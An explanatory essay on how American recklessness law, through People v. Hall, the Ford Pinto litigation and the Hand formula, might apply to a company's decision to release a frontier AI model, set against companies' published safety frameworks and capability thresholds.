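# What counts as a substantial and unjustifiable risk when releasing a frontier AI model

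## The legal test and the companies' thresholds in outline

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. The company that builds one decides when to release it and whether to offer it to a few selected customers, to the public through a website, or to anyone who wants to download the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it on their own machines. Most uses are helpful or harmless. The dangers that most worry companies and legislators are unlikely but would cause great harm, such as a terrorist group getting working advice on a biological weapon, or criminals automating attacks on a power grid. Any company that releases a model accepts some risk (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*), but nobody has settled how much is too much.

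American criminal law has long punished some people who risk the lives of others, but many more go unpunished. The distinction depends largely on whether the person consciously disregarded a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". AI companies use different thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They have been writing these themselves since 2023, and the thresholds mostly describe what a model can do.

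### Recklessness, part by part

The phrase "substantial and unjustifiable risk" comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a draft criminal code that the American Law Institute (ALI) published in 1962. The ALI is a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, so its code binds nobody until a legislature enacts some version of it. The United States has fifty-two criminal codes (one for each state, one for the District of Columbia and a federal one), and *The American Model Penal Code* (Robinson and Dubber, 2007) counts thirty-four state enactments that show the ALI code's influence. Congress tried several times to overhaul the federal code but never succeeded.

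Under section 2.02(2)(c), a person is reckless about a result when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that his conduct will cause it. Considering the nature and purpose of his conduct and the circumstances he knew of, disregarding the risk must also involve a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would act in his position. Recklessness therefore has four elements to prove: the person was aware of the risk, the risk was substantial, it was unjustifiable, and disregarding it was a gross deviation.

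State versions of the test differ slightly. New York's version, in the text the New York State Senate publishes, compares the defendant with a "reasonable person" instead of a law-abiding one. The Hawaii State Legislature's *§702-206 Definitions of states of mind* treats a risk as substantial and unjustifiable if disregarding it involves a gross deviation, which more or less combines three parts of the test.

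Recklessness differs from carelessness in requiring awareness of the risk, but scholars disagree about what exactly the defendant must be aware of. Simons (2022), in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, an essay first printed in 2003, reads the drafters' commentary as requiring the defendant to realise that the risk is substantial, but not that it is unjustifiable. ("Mens rea" means a guilty state of mind.) The Code's text leaves this open, and at least one other scholar, Joshua Dressler, would require awareness of both. If Simons is right, an executive who knew that a release carried a serious chance of mass death could not avoid liability just by sincerely believing it was worth the risk, because the jury would decide that question.

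Simons notes that courts have disagreed on the harder case of a person who sees a risk but wrongly concludes that it is tiny. In 1975 New York's highest court considered a man who fatally stabbed someone, believing he could stop the victim's heartbeat and then stab him harmlessly. The court held that the jury should have had the option of convicting him of negligent homicide instead of reckless manslaughter. In 1997 an Arizona appeals court accepted that a youth who rode a shopping cart on two wheels through a busy car park, confident of his skill, was not conscious of the risk to the cars. But a Texas court upheld a conviction for reckless manslaughter after a "quick-draw" game with a loaded gun, apparently regardless of how small the defendant thought the danger was. An AI company that tests its model and rates the danger as low has far better grounds for its confidence than the man in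 the New York case, but it would be making the same kind of legal argument, and the outcome might depend on the state.

The Code gives no figure for "substantial", and the Colorado Supreme Court held in *People v. Hall* that a probability well below 50% can be enough if the possible harm is grave. Whether a risk is "unjustifiable" depends partly on the reason for taking it. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* reproduces the drafters' example of a surgeon who performs an operation that will very probably kill the patient, reasonably believing that the patient has no safer chance. The surgeon is not reckless, even though the risk is very large. It is harder to judge whether a commercial purpose justifies a risk, as Indiana's prosecution of Ford over the Pinto showed.

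The last part of the test is gross deviation. The drafters conceded that any statement of this final value judgement begs the question, and that the jury has to look at the conduct and decide whether to condemn it. Jurors judging a driver or a surgeon can draw on a settled idea of what careful people do. But only a few companies develop frontier models, and they have done so for only a few years, so their own published practices would probably be the main evidence of what a law-abiding developer does.

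### The ladder of mental states

Recklessness is the third most serious of the four levels of culpability in section 2.02. A person acts purposely if causing the result is his conscious object, and knowingly if he is aware that the result is practically certain. Negligence, the least serious level, applies when he should have been aware of the risk but was not. Like recklessness, criminal negligence under the Code requires a gross deviation, but the deviation is from the care a reasonable person would take. Ordinary civil negligence requires only a failure to take that care. Strict liability is not one of the four levels, because it applies regardless of the defendant's state of mind or degree of care.

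The difference between knowledge and recklessness can matter a good deal. In *Borden v. United States*, a 2021 case on longer sentences for repeat violent offenders, the Supreme Court held that a crime that a person can commit recklessly is not a "violent felony" under the sentencing statute. According to ALI's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021), Justice Elena Kagan's plurality opinion drew on the Code's ranking of mental states and treated recklessness, or insufficient concern about a risk of injury, as less blameworthy than a deliberate choice to injure.

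Recklessness fits a decision to release a frontier model better than the adjacent levels of fault, knowledge and negligence. No company is practically certain that its next model will kill a particular person, and a company that spends months testing for weapons knowledge can't easily claim it was unaware of the danger.

However, recklessness is only a state of mind, and a prosecutor also needs a crime that it applies to. Reckless manslaughter requires a death, though many states also have an offence of reckless endangerment, for which the danger alone is enough. With AI, the killer will often be a user of the model rather than its developer. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, considers charging the developer as an accomplice and finds that this mostly won't work, because an accomplice must intend to further the crime. Federal prosecutors charged FedEx with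 shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings, then dropped the case four days into the trial. Charging the developer directly, for its own recklessness, avoids the need to prove intent but has also been hard. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part and charged the distracted backup driver.

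A court is therefore least likely to judge a release through a criminal conviction. The other routes differ in who brings the case and how much that party must show.

| Proceeding | Who brings it | What that party must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal conviction | A state or federal prosecutor | Every element of the crime, including the mental state, beyond reasonable doubt |
| Civil damages | The injured person or the family | Usually that the company failed to take reasonable care, or supplied a defective product, and so caused the harm; more likely than not is enough |
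| Punitive damages | The same claimant, in the same suit | Conduct worse than negligence, typically malice or conscious disregard of others' safety; many states require clear and convincing evidence |
| Injunction (an order to stop or change something) | A private claimant or a government lawyer | A legal wrong, under way or threatened, that money paid afterwards would not put right |
| Regulatory fine | An agency or attorney general | Breach of a duty in a statute, often with no injury and no particular state of mind |

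Something close to recklessness matters in the first and third rows. A claimant can win ordinary damages by proving much less, and a regulator may need to prove only that the company broke a rule.

### How a company decides on a release

Companies now write some of those rules themselves. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to write such a framework, publish it and comply with it, so a company that ignores its own policy may be breaking the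 law.

The process begins with tests during training and before release. Staff and outside experts ask the model about pathogens or computer intrusion, compare what novices achieve with and without its help, and try to trick it into assisting with an attack. A single round of tests can miss capabilities, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, treats one-off results as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

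The company then compares the results with its thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the older and more general policy, has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use biological or chemical weapons.

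When a model crosses a threshold, the company must add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, identity checks for users who need fuller access, and tighter security around the weights. Crossing it does not by itself prevent release. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity, and gave stronger safeguards as the consequence.

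Each company has a process for deciding whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. If their case depends heavily on marginal risk (the argument that a release adds little to the danger other developers' models already pose), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must also approve. These processes would give a court a short list of people whose awareness of the risk it could examine.

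The companies usually then publish a report. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed to publishing its findings with each frontier release. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

The companies keep revising their policies. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its own. Anyone judging a release afterwards would need to know which version applied when the model was released.

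### Why a capability threshold is only a stand-in for risk

A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen poses little danger if only ten vetted scientists can use it and a great deal if anyone can download it, so the risk depends on access as well as capability. It also depends on how many people want to do harm, what else they would need, and whether the safeguards hold.

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues distinguished risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm, from other kinds of threshold, and much of the later discussion relies on this distinction. In their template for a risk threshold, the chance of cybercriminals using a model to do a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. Other industries use specific numbers. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent safe flight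 and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

At the time, AI companies appeared to have no such limits. Koessler and colleagues thought companies should set some, partly so that they would decide what was acceptable before they had a finished product they wanted to sell. But they did not want numerical limits to determine individual releases, because estimates of AI risk were too unreliable and a hard limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. As a compromise, they proposed starting from a tolerable level of risk, working out which capabilities would push a model past it, and using those capabilities as the working threshold. A capability threshold derived this way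 has a defensible link to risk, which may be missing if a company picked the threshold because it sounded alarming or was easy to test.

Capability can also be hard to measure. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

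A capability threshold covers little of the definition of recklessness. It includes no estimate of how many people would attempt an attack, how often the safeguards would stop them or how many people would die if they succeeded, and it leaves out the benefits of the release. In court, it might matter most as evidence of awareness. Executives who set a threshold, tested for it and recorded that the model had crossed it could hardly claim later that they were unaware of the risk. But if the same records contained a careful argument that the safeguards had made the residual risk very small, the company would be relying on the unsettled law about people who see a danger but underestimate it.

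The newest policies come somewhat closer to addressing the legal questions. OpenAI now estimates both the probability and the severity of several kinds of harm, and writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It counts harm as severe if one incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Anthropic promises to explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify their risks. Neither company commits to a probability of catastrophe at which it would refuse to release a model.

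Legislators have mostly followed the companies' approach. SB 53 requires thresholds for judging whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the European Union's code of practice defines its tiers by capability and makes risk estimates optional. A company could meet all these requirements and still face a jury that has to decide how likely the deaths were, how many deaths its executives thought possible, and whether the release was worth the risk.

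## People v. Hall: how likely a harm must be

On 20 April 1997, the last day of the ski season in Vail, Colorado, a lift operator named Nathan Hall finished his shift and skied down towards the base of the mountain. Witnesses saw him skiing straight downhill very fast, leaning back with his ski tips in the air and his arms out for balance. He flew off a knoll, saw people below him and could not stop because of the bumps. He hit Allen Cobb, who was crossing the slope, and Cobb died of head injuries.

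Prosecutors charged Hall with reckless manslaughter. Before any jury heard the case, three courts decided whether his skiing could have created a "substantial" risk of death, even though skiers rarely kill each other.

### From "more likely than not" to one in six

The county court dismissed the charge at a preliminary hearing, where prosecutors need only show enough evidence for a trial. It thought Hall had merely skied too fast for the conditions, which seemed much less dangerous than firing a gun at someone or kicking an unconscious person in the head, as defendants in earlier Colorado cases had done. The district court agreed and held that the risk was substantial only if death was "at least more likely than not". Even a very bad skier is hardly ever that likely to kill someone, so under this rule nearly all dangerous skiing, and most dangerous driving, could not have counted as reckless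 manslaughter.

The Colorado Supreme Court reversed that decision in *People v. Hall* (2000). It held that a court must weigh the likelihood of the harm together with its magnitude, so a risk of death can be substantial even if the chance of death is well below 50%. The court gave the example of a person who loads one bullet into a revolver, points it at someone's head and pulls the trigger, which creates a substantial risk even though the chance of death is at most one in six. A high chance of a very minor harm probably isn't a substantial risk.

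One in six is about 17%, so the revolver example is little help with rare disasters. Hall's skiing is a better guide to how unlikely a harm can be and still count as a substantial risk. A detective testified that he knew of only two other deaths from collisions between skiers on Vail mountain in eleven years. When discussing a separate element of the crime, the court called the risk that Hall would kill someone "probably slight", but it still held that a jury could find the risk substantial.

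The court looked closely at how Hall had skied. A local judge who was an expert skier testified that Hall had passed him at about three times his own speed. The coroner compared Cobb's skull fracture with those of people thrown from moving cars. The court warned against describing conduct so generally that the description leaves out the danger. Installing a heater is normally safe, for instance, but a Connecticut defendant had created a substantial risk of a fatal fire by wiring a 120-volt heater to a 240-volt circuit. By the same reasoning, an AI company would not help its case much by arguing that releasing a chatbot is usually harmless. A court would consider the release of the particular model, including its test results and any gaps in its safeguards that the company knew about.

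Hall skied that way only for his own enjoyment, and the court thought a jury could find that this did not justify the danger. A Colorado statute gave Hall the primary duty to avoid people below him on the slope, and the court treated an extreme breach of that duty as possible evidence of a gross deviation. A developer's extreme breach of a statutory duty to follow its published safety framework might be similar evidence.

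Hall could not remember the collision, and he never admitted to thinking that he might kill someone. The Colorado Supreme Court held that a jury could infer his awareness from his background. He had raced in high school, his coach had taught him to ski under control, and he worked for the resort. A jury could also consider what a reasonable person with the same training would have understood. However, it could not convict Hall of recklessness if he had in fact failed to notice the risk, however obvious it would have been to others. Expertise therefore tends to count against a defendant. A researcher who has spent years testing models for help with biological weapons would find it harder than most people to deny having thought about the danger. (Whether a company as a whole can be aware of something is a further problem.)

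The court decided only that the case should go to trial, and it had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the prosecution. The jury then convicted Hall of criminally negligent homicide, a lesser crime than reckless manslaughter. He received 90 days in jail and three years' probation, and had to pay $18,000 to Cobb's family. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 2002. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing*, Hall was the first skier in the United States convicted of killing someone in a collision.

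The Colorado Supreme Court had noted that the same risk suffices for both crimes, which differ only in whether the defendant noticed it. So if the jurors followed the law, their lesser verdict means they thought Hall's skiing was dangerous enough for manslaughter but were not sure that he knew it. Juries don't give reasons, and this one may have compromised. But the verdict seems to have depended on whether Hall was aware of the risk, although lawyers cite the case on how probable a harm must be.

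### A fixed floor or a sliding scale

*Hall* rules out 50% as the minimum probability of harm but doesn't set another. Simons describes two ways to read "substantial".

On one reading, "substantial" sets a fixed minimum probability. The defendant must have been aware of, say, at least a 5% risk, whether the harm is a bruise, a death or the sale of alcohol to a minor. (The 5% is Simons's illustration and comes from no statute.) The *Model Penal Code* already treats knowledge this way, since a person must believe a result is practically certain, however serious or trivial it is.

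On the other reading, the necessary probability varies. It might fall as the harm gets worse, so that a 1% risk of death would count as substantial but a risk of injury would have to reach 10%. It might also fall when the defendant has no good reason for what he is doing. Simons imagines someone who fires a gun into the air to frighten another person and accidentally kills somebody. The chance of killing anyone was tiny, but many people would still call the shooter reckless.

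The drafters' commentary partly supports each reading. It mostly treats awareness of a substantial risk as a separate requirement, which suggests a floor. But according to one footnote, smaller risks might be enough "if there is no pretense of any justification". In *Hall*, the court clearly adopted the part of the sliding scale that depends on severity. It is less clear whether the court adopted the rest, because it treated justification as a separate step after deciding how substantial the risk was.

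Robinson (2003), in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, also describes a sliding scale, on which the less probable a harm is, the more serious it must be before the criminal law prohibits the risk. He objects that people can't learn from the Code in advance which risks are prohibited, because it defines only when someone deserves blame for disregarding or overlooking one. An acquittal could therefore mean that the risk was acceptable, or that it was unacceptable but the defendant had some excuse for not appreciating it, and the public can't tell which. Robinson suggests that people can get some guidance from whether others have commonly tolerated a similar risk. AI developers have only a few years of such history, most of it created by the developers themselves, which is far less than skiers and drivers have.

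Alexander (2000), in *Insufficient concern*, proposed abolishing the floor. On his view, knowingly imposing even a tiny risk can be reckless, and imposing a large one can be acceptable, depending on how good the reason is. He imagines someone using a Russian roulette machine on an unwilling victim, with an extremely low chance of killing them. Under a 5% floor, that person would not be reckless, which seems wrong.

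Joshua Dressler replied that recklessness should mean taking a risk that is "substantially or grossly unjustifiable", and that the prosecution should have to prove the defendant realised the risk was very likely unjustifiable. The operator of the roulette machine would presumably still be guilty, since he knows he has no excuse. But an executive who sincerely believed that a dangerous release would benefit humanity would have a much better defence under Dressler's definition than under Alexander's.

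Simons tentatively favours dropping the word "substantial", while admitting that the test might become less precise. For very large harms, the case for dropping it, or at least for using a sliding scale, seems obvious. Under a fixed 5% floor, a person could knowingly take a 4% chance of destroying a city, for fun, without being reckless. But almost everything people do carries a tiny risk of death, so without a floor the test would depend entirely on whether the risk was justified and how far the conduct departed from what law-abiding people do.

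### Seeing a risk and thinking it small

A defendant must know that the risk is substantial, but need not know that it is unjustifiable. Simons thinks it implausible that a person should escape liability by believing it fine to endanger others. The size of a risk is a matter of fact, but whether it is worth taking is a judgement on behalf of everyone it affects. If the defendant's own opinion decided this, the people with the most inflated view of their projects would have the most freedom to endanger others. Simons gives the example of a speeding driver who sees a pedestrian and tells his passenger that he can probably avoid him, "but anyway, it's worth the risk". The driver has noticed a substantial risk, and his opinion that it is worth taking doesn't excuse him. Some states have made this clearer by rewording their definitions so that the disregard of the risk, rather than the risk itself,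 must be unjustifiable.

This leaves more room for a defendant to argue that he saw the risk but sincerely thought it was tiny. Courts have disagreed about whether such a person is reckless. Even if a court accepts the defence, he may still be convicted. Simons assumes that he is at least criminally negligent if the risk was unjustifiable and his conduct was a gross deviation from reasonable care. In a case about a death, that could mean a conviction for the same crime as Hall's.

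Alexander later took the actor's point of view further in *Crime and Culpability* (2009), written mainly with Kimberly Ferzan. According to Simons's *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, they hold that criminal liability should always require conscious awareness of risk. They measure the risk as the actor estimates it, so a driver who is sure he can stop in time deserves no punishment even if he is badly wrong. This view would protect an AI developer who sincerely but foolishly believed a dangerous model was safe.

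One reason to doubt that courts would be so generous is that it matters why the person thought the risk was small. In many courts, a drug courier who deliberately avoids looking in the package is as guilty as one who knows what it contains. A developer would be in a similar position if it skipped an obvious test because it feared the result. Simons also suggests that people who underestimate a risk because they don't care about the victims may deserve as much blame as people who see it clearly.

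David Treiman, whose 1981 article on recklessness both Simons and the Colorado court cite, considered a person who knows he has little idea how large a risk is. Treiman suggested that if that person realises the risk could well be substantial, it may be right to treat him as aware of a substantial risk. Frontier developers often seem to be in this position, since their best estimate of a risk may be low while they know their tests can miss capabilities. Treiman's suggestion would make it hard for them to rely on the estimate alone.

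Precautions help a defendant more. In *People v. Reagan*, a 1999 New York case, an employer had people working near a dangerous pressurised water pipe. It had consulted city officials and warned the workers to avoid the pipe. The state's highest court found no reckless endangerment, because the defendants had tried to avert the risk and so had not disregarded it. An AI company could make the same argument about its safeguards. But Simons notes that Treiman's version of the argument may not cover someone who reduces a risk and knows that the remaining risk is still substantial.

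### Equal expected deaths at different odds

Suppose one release has a 1 in 100 chance of causing 1,000 deaths, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing 100,000. Multiplying probability by deaths gives 10 expected deaths for each. How the two risks compare depends on which reading of "substantial" is used.

| How to read "substantial" | 1 in 100 chance of 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths |
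|---|---|---|
| Fixed floor of 5% | Too unlikely | Too unlikely |
| Floor of 1% for any risk of death | Just substantial | Too unlikely |
| 1% for one death, falling in proportion to the number of deaths | Substantial, at 1,000 times the minimum | Substantial, at 1,000 times the minimum |
| No floor (Alexander) | Depends on the reason for the release | Depends on the reason for the release |

In the third row, the minimum probability falls to 1 in 100,000 for a thousand deaths and to 1 in 10 million for a hundred thousand deaths. Both releases exceed their minimum by the same factor because their expected deaths are equal.

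*Hall* points towards the third row but doesn't require anyone to multiply the probability by the number of deaths. Its examples involve a few deaths at most, and the court had no reason to decide whether a thousandth of the probability is enough when a thousand times as many people could die. A jury might well be reluctant to call a 1 in 10,000 chance substantial, however many deaths the multiplication gives. Or it might find the prospect of 100,000 deaths so appalling that any real chance would be enough. It's hard to predict which reaction would prevail, and each side's lawyers would present the numbers in the way that encouraged the reaction they wanted.

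The smaller probability is also much harder to establish. Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, but there is a 1% chance that its analysis contains a serious mistake and the true figure is 1 in 10. The overall probability is then about 1 in 900, roughly eleven times the company's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. An executive who understood this could not honestly claim to believe the risk was only 1 in 10,000.

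### Counting by the user or by the release

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing the death of any given user, and a billion people use it. The expected number of deaths is 100. The risk to each user is far below any floor that Simons discusses, but if the deaths are independent of each other, the release as a whole is practically certain to cause at least one.

A fixed minimum probability works badly for model releases. With the same risk per user, the chance of at least one death passes 5% at about 513,000 users, so a company could reach a 5% minimum just by gaining users. If the court instead measured the risk to each user separately, the company would never reach the minimum, however many people used the model.

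The cases lean towards assessing the likelihood of harm across a whole release. In *Hall*, the Colorado Supreme Court held that the defendant need not endanger a specific individual, and it considered his skiing over a considerable distance, not just the moment when he hit Cobb. Four years earlier it had upheld a drunk driver's conviction for reckless child abuse after he hit a car with children in it. He didn't know they were there, but he had disregarded the risk that any car on the road might contain children. In the case of a driver who may have fallen asleep at the wheel, a Texas court allowed the jury to apply recklessness to his driving generally. A release is similarly a single decision that exposes many strangers to danger. But every large manufacturer knows that its products will occasionally hurt someone, and Simons warns that if it is enough to know that a type of conduct is dangerous,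 many or most cases of negligence become recklessness.

Counting by the release also seems to justify too serious a charge, because a company that is practically certain somebody will die would then be guilty of killing knowingly, which is worse than recklessness. In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), Simons contrasts a motorist who drives through a junction aware that he is likely to injure a pedestrian with a builder who starts a large construction project confident that some workers will get hurt. The builder may be more certain of causing an injury, yet people generally judge the motorist much more harshly. Simons gives a qualified defence of that judgement. It would be strange if a builder whose precautions were adequate on each of a hundred small sites became a knowing wrongdoer by combining the sites into one large project.

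The same reasoning suggests that 100 expected deaths among a billion users would not make a developer a murderer, or even necessarily reckless. Those deaths still matter, most naturally in deciding whether the risk was justified. Because the benefits also grow with the number of users, weighing a 1 in 10 million risk of death against one user's benefit is equivalent to weighing 100 deaths against the benefit to a billion users. That equivalence fails if the people who die are bystanders who never used the model, or if a cheap safeguard would have saved most of them.

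Rules written for single disasters can also miss this kind of harm. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident, so 100 separate deaths would not qualify. A court could count those deaths together and also consider when the company learned of them. If they were spread over a year, the company might well hear of several in the first few months. Keeping the model available after that would be a new decision, and a prosecutor would find it much easier to prove awareness for that decision than for the original release.

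## The Ford Pinto: when benefits justify a risk of death

A substantial risk of death can be lawful if the purpose is good enough, as when a surgeon performs a desperate operation. In Robinson's example, building a hospital may justify the danger of blasting with dynamite, but entertaining an explosives club might not, even if the danger is identical.

Companies usually have more mixed purposes. They want to make money by selling something useful at a price people can pay, and extra precautions can make the product more expensive or less useful. The most famous American attempt to judge such mixed purposes concerned the Pinto, a small car Ford sold in the 1970s that could catch fire when hit from behind.

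### The Hand formula and the risk-utility test

Civil courts had a method for weighing precautions long before the Pinto. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. The federal judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner had been careless. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the loss the accident would cause (L). If B is less than P × L, the owner has a duty to take the precaution.

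Suppose a $10 part would remove a 1 in 100,000 chance that a car kills someone, and a court values a life at $2 million. The expected loss, P × L, is $20, so the manufacturer should fit the part. If the part only halves that chance, it prevents $10 of expected loss and costs $10, so the manufacturer could reasonably decide either way.

Economists therefore apply the formula to one precaution at a time. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, the economist Kip Viscusi describes safety as efficient when a little more of it would cost as much as the harm it prevented. A manufacturer can't excuse leaving out a $2 shield by showing that a $200 redesign would have been wasteful.

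Product law has its own version, the risk-utility test, which California calls the risk-benefit test. Tamura's 1981 opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, one of the Pinto cases, quotes it from a 1978 decision, *Barker v. Lull Engineering*. A design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its benefits do not outweigh its dangers. Under the second test, the jury considers how grave and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and how it would have made the product worse. Once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweighed the dangers. The jury may also use hindsight, so a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution can still lose.

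Failing either test makes a company liable for damages, but recklessness requires much more. A company that skips a $9 precaution against a $10 expected loss has made a small error. If it knows the expected loss is $900 and still skips the precaution, its choice starts to look like a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do. Neither formula sets the ratio at which an error becomes a gross deviation.

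### What Ford's memo calculated

The figures below come from Mother Jones' *11 vs Burn Death* (1977), which reproduced an internal Ford memo on the costs and benefits of making vehicles leak less fuel.

| Item | Number | Each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
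| All benefits | | | $49.53 million |
| Cost of modifying cars and light trucks | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.50 million |

On these figures, the modification would have cost nearly three times the value placed on the harm it would have prevented. In the popular version of the story, Ford made this calculation for the Pinto and decided it would be cheaper to let customers burn and pay their families than to spend $11 on each car.

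The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected this version in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The memo was about fuel leaking when a vehicle rolls over, but the Pinto controversy was about rear-end collisions. The 12.5 million vehicles were a year's sales for the whole American market. Ford wrote the memo for the federal safety regulator, which was considering a rollover standard. The $200,000 was the regulator's own estimate of what a death cost society, not a forecast of what Ford would pay in lawsuits.

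Writers kept repeating the Pinto legend after it had been corrected. MacCoun told the story of the $11 part in a law review article, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, nine years after Schwartz's article. WardsAuto, a trade publication, repeated the old story of exploding Pintos while covering Toyota's sudden-acceleration problems, and then had to retract it.

Schwartz also thought the Pinto was less of a firetrap than its reputation suggests. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) cites his figures, in which about 7.0 Pintos per million had a fatal accident with fire each year, compared with 7.3 per million for small cars generally. The Pinto's overall death rate was slightly below the average for its class. In one Ford analysis, however, its rate of deaths in rear-end collisions with fire was about a fifth higher than that of comparable cars, though Schwartz warned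 against concluding much from this.

Even with the legend corrected, the memo's calculation is still wrong. Its conclusion depends almost entirely on valuing each death at $200,000. At any value above about $690,000, with the other figures unchanged, the modification would have been worth making. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, argues that companies should use the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people will pay to avoid small risks of dying. American transport policy at the time of his paper put that value at $9.1 million. That is roughly $1.7 million in early-1970s prices, at which preventing the 180 deaths alone would have been worth more than twice the cost of the modification.

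A rough calculation for the Pinto's actual fault is just as sensitive to the value placed on a life. The California court listed changes, at $15.30 a car, that would have made the tank safe in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Making them on the roughly 1.4 million cars covered by the 1978 recall would have cost about $21 million. Federal investigators had counted 27 deaths in fires after rear-end collisions. Those deaths come to $5.4 million at $200,000 each and $46 million at $1.7 million. The changes would not have prevented every death, and these totals leave out the survivors' burns. Even so, under the Hand formula, Ford's duty to make all the changes could depend on which value is used. A $2.35 shield on every car would have been easier to justify. It would have cost $3.3 million in total, so even at $200,000 a life it would have been worth fitting if it had prevented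 at least 17 of the 27 deaths.

### Two trials

In May 1972 Lilly Gray was driving a six-month-old Pinto, with 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw as her passenger, when it stalled on a California freeway. The Pinto burst into flames when a Ford Galaxie hit it from behind. Gray died a few days later, and Grimshaw survived with severe burns to his face and body.

The jury in the civil case never saw the famous memo, because the trial judge excluded it. But jurors learned that the fuel tank had failed Ford's own crash tests at 21 miles per hour, and that the results had reached the executives who approved the car. They also saw a report by Ford engineers that managers discussed in April 1971. It recommended saving $10.9 million by waiting until 1976 to add protective linings, at $4 or $8 a car, to most of Ford's range. The report is much better evidence than the memo, because it shows a real trade-off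 between money and protection against rear-end fires.

The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages on top of his compensation. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the lower figure. Ford argued that punitive damages required intent to injure. Tamura held that conscious disregard of the probability of injury was enough. He also held that ordinary damages might not deter a manufacturer that found it cheaper to pay them than to fix the defect.

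In August 1978 a van hit a 1973 Pinto on an Indiana highway, killing three teenagers, two sisters and their cousin. The local prosecutor charged Ford with reckless homicide, the first such charge against a car manufacturer over a faulty design. The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980.

| | Grimshaw's civil case | Indiana's prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind needed for punishment | Conscious disregard of probable injury | Recklessness |
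| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Ford's early crash tests | The jury heard about them | The judge excluded tests on pre-1973 Pintos |
| The collision | The Galaxie had braked to between 28 and 37 miles per hour | Prosecutors claimed a 15 mile-per-hour difference in speed, but a witness suggested the Pinto had stopped |
| Money at stake | $125 million, cut to $3.5 million | A fine of at most $30,000 |

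The Indiana trial was also narrower than its reputation suggests. An amendment to the state's homicide law had taken effect only about six weeks before the crash, so the case turned largely on whether Ford was reckless in not warning owners and repairing their cars that summer, after it had agreed to a recall. According to *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017), the jurors later said they thought Ford had been negligent, but that its decisions did not meet Indiana's standard for homicide. The two verdicts are therefore consistent, but they don't show what a criminal jury would have decided if it had seen the early crash tests in a case about the design itself.

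Epstein argued in *Is Pinto a Criminal?* that Ford should not have been prosecuted. Civil law encourages manufacturers to weigh the cost of precautions against the harm they prevent, so some accidents will happen that the manufacturer foresaw but does not have to pay for. Epstein thought it absurd for criminal law to treat this calculation as proof of guilt when civil law permits it. He would require bad faith, meaning that Ford's own people believed the car was unreasonably dangerous and sold it anyway. An honest mistake in weighing costs against lives would be a complete defence.

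The objection to punishing the calculation itself is convincing, but Epstein's bad-faith requirement goes too far, because it would acquit an executive who honestly valued a life at $1,000. If Simons is right that the defendant's own opinion doesn't settle whether a risk was justified, an engineer's sincere belief that the tank was in the right place would help the defence, but the jury could still find the belief a grossly bad judgement about other people's lives.

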